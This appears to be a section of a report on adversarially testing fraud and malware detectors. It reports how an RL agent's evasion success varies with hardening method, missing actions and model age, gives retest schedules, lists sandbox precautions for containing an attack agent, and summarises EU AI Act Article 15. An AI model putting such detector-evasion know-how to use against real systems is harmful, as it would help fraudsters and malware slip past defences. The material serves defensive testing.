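$$\text{original}=0.90-0.54a,\qquad \text{hardened}=0.88-0.08a$$

The hardened detector catches more fraud when over about 4.3% of frauds use the agent. If 10% do, it catches 130 more frauds a month and raises 2,985 more false alarms, or about 23 for each additional fraud caught. If all of them do, it catches 2,200 more frauds a month with the same increase in false alarms.

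A detector can also become resistant to the attack used in its training but remain vulnerable to another. McFadden and colleagues hardened one set of detectors with REPLICANT and another with the best earlier Android attack, which picks the change that looks most useful at each step. They then ran both attacks on both sets.

| Detectors hardened with | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the greedy attack |
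|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Some individual results were far from the averages. After training on the greedy attack, the random forest let through only 7.8% of malware from that attack but 77.4% from REPLICANT. A developer who retested it with only the greedy attack would have thought it safe. Training with REPLICANT gave broader protection, but the greedy attack still evaded one detector, HCC, 51.2% of the time. A retest should therefore include at least one attack not used in training.

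Hardening was weakest against changes that were missing from the training. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using only half of the possible changes to an app. An agent limited to the same half succeeded in 8.7% of its attacks. The researchers then gave the agent the remaining changes in five steps, and its success rate reached 91.3% once it had them all. Against detectors hardened with the greedy attack, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%, so the better training method's advantage shrank from 40.8 percentage points to 4.8.

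For the bank, a similar change might be a tool that lets thieves imitate the cardholder's phone. A detector hardened only against changes in amount, hour and merchant would not have trained on any examples of this. The bank could add changes it thinks thieves will soon be able to make to the training data, but would probably have to accept more false alarms.

### Older detectors are easier to attack

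A detector that never changes becomes easier to evade as malware grows less like the detector's training data. The table combines two results from McFadden and colleagues. The first column of figures is for detectors trained on 2021 apps. The attack figures are averages across detectors from both training years, except in the last row, which includes only detectors trained on 2021 apps.

| Age of the malware relative to the training data | Missed without an attack | Success of REPLICANT | Success of random changes |
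|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% | 87.6% |

These are black-box attacks on malware that every detector had caught before the attack. By the third year, a typical detector caught only 5% of unaltered malware, and the agent could get about 95% of that 5% past the detector, which left it catching roughly 0.2% of all malware. Attackers also needed less skill, since the trained agent's lead over random changes shrank from almost 24 percentage points to about eight.

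*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* studied the same problem over a longer period, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It tested seven types of model on two kinds of features. Static features record what an app declares, such as the permissions it asks for, and dynamic features count the requests it makes to the operating system while running. The researchers ran the apps on real phones and on emulators (programs that imitate a phone).

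They first trained each model on a single year and attacked it with apps from that year and each later year. Robust accuracy fell as the gap between the training year and the apps' year widened. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of robust accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that a wider gap always went with a larger loss.

The researchers then retrained the models on all the data available up to each year. With static features, retraining reduced the average loss of robust accuracy, relative to testing in the same year as training, from 10.5 to 3.6 percentage points on emulators and from 9.6 to 1.4 on real phones. With dynamic features, the loss grew from 18.0 to 22.7 points on emulators and from 16.9 to 18.7 on real phones. The study's general conclusion that retraining partly restores robustness therefore holds only for static features.

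The results for dynamic features provide little evidence about attacks. Without retraining, the main attack overturned only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so nearly all the lost accuracy came from drift. With static features, the attack overturned around 20%.

The main attack took a single gradient step on a surrogate model. A second attack, SPSA, estimated the gradient on the same surrogate from random trial changes. Its success rate was zero in every setting the study reports for models without retraining, because the attack was faulty. An app either requests a permission or does not, so the researchers rounded each altered feature to 0 or 1. If the attack raised a feature from 0 to 0.3, rounding returned it to 0. Rounding and the other rules for valid features removed all of SPSA's changes to static features, so the models were tested on unaltered apps.

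The researchers noticed this because they counted changes before and after applying the rules, and they warn against treating the zeros as evidence of robustness. The same count would be useful in any retest, since a new rule in the bank's software could disable an old attack without making the detector safer. The study altered only lists of features, and nobody checked whether a working app could have the altered features.

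### When to retest

Any update to the model should trigger a new attack test, even if the update has nothing to do with security. In the three-year experiment, routine active learning alone raised attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. Updates also include new alert thresholds and changes to the software that prepares the features.

When attackers gain new means, the tester should first revise the threat model and then attack within its new limits. If the price of a stolen card falls from $10 to $1, a fraudster with a likely budget of $600 can make 3,000 attempts instead of 300, at five attempts per card. If thieves get a tool that imitates the cardholder's phone, the agent needs to be able to do that too.

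When a monitor raises an alarm, the bank should rule out faulty data and then repeat the attack on recent payments. Whether honest customers or fraudsters caused the alarm, the old test no longer reflects the payments that the detector receives. The bank should not postpone a retest just because the monitor is silent, since 500 adaptive frauds a month were too few to affect it.

**Time has passed.** Retesting on a fixed schedule covers changes that nobody noticed. To choose the interval, the bank can train copies of the detector on its records up to three, six and twelve months ago, then have the agent attack each copy with recent frauds. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of frauds against the current detector and on 62%, 66% and 75% against the copies. If the bank will tolerate a rise of five percentage points, it should retest about every five months.

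Repeating an old attack is quick, but it can give a false sense of progress. Suppose the bank retrains its detector on the agent's successful payments, but leaves out the 200 frauds from its original test and everything the agent did with them. The agent got 120 of those 200 past the old detector. The bank now tries three attacks on the new one.

| Attack on the retrained detector | Payments that pass |
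|---|---|
| Submit the 120 successful payments again | 6 of 120, or 5% |
| Let the old agent alter all 200 frauds again | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Train a new agent and let it alter all 200 | 90 of 200, or 45% |

The first two results show that the bank has closed most of the gaps it knew about. The third can be compared with the original 60%, because in both tests the agent practised on a surrogate of the detector it attacked. The bank can run the quick checks as soon as each new version is ready, then train a new agent before releasing that version. The new agent needs a surrogate of the new version, or it will be practising against the old one.

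### Containing the test agent

Each retest runs a program designed to get past a security system, so the tester has to control what the program can reach. The reinforcement-learning agent for the bank has only 45 actions, each of which changes a payment or a submission. The main danger is that someone connects it to the live payment system by mistake. An agent based on a language model is much harder to predict because it can write and run its own programs.

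These precautions would suit a test at the bank.

1. **Separate the systems.** Run the agent and a copy of the detector on machines with no connection to the internet or to live payments. Put any software the agent needs on those machines in advance.
2. **Check the separation.** Before the agent starts, have a person try to reach an outside address from inside the test, and repeat this after every change to the setup. The check should include indirect routes, such as the service that looks up website names.
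3. **Remove anything of value.** Use invented card numbers, and passwords that work only inside the test.
4. **Protect the scoring and the records.** Keep both on a machine that the agent cannot read or alter, and block communication between agents unless the test requires it.
5. **Set limits.** Cap the number of queries, the running time and the number of agents, and give a person who is watching the test a way to cut the power or the connection.

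Some tests need the live system, since a copy may lack its other layers of defence. In these tests, the agent can propose payments for a person to submit, using the bank's own cards and with written permission from the merchants and payment companies involved. The bank should mark these payments in its records. Otherwise, the model may be trained on them in the next update as if they were real customers' payments, and they may distort the monitor's reference data.

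The bank should also limit access to the test results, at least until it has fixed the weaknesses they reveal, because a list of payments that pass the detector would be useful to a thief.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks

In the European Union, some operators and developers will also have legal reasons to test for both errors and attacks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The bank would first have to find out whether its detector is in that class.

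*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers ordinary failures and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the systems or their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. A fraud detector that retrains only on payments it flagged could create such a feedback loop.

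Paragraph 5 covers people who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance without authorisation. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. These include inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion"), poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, and notes that the latter often concerns shifts in the data distribution. On this reading, replaying last December's payments would help to show compliance with paragraph 4 but would not test resistance to evasion, which falls under paragraph 5.

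Article 15 sets no minimum for robust accuracy and does not require a particular test. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the metrics used. The article also requires these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A single attack test before release would be weak evidence of consistent performance, because attack success changed so much with routine updates and with age.

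These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems listed in Annex III, according to both the European Commission and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The latter gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under Annex I. The delay allows time for technical standards that will explain how to comply. Once those standards are published in the Official Journal, systems that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations.
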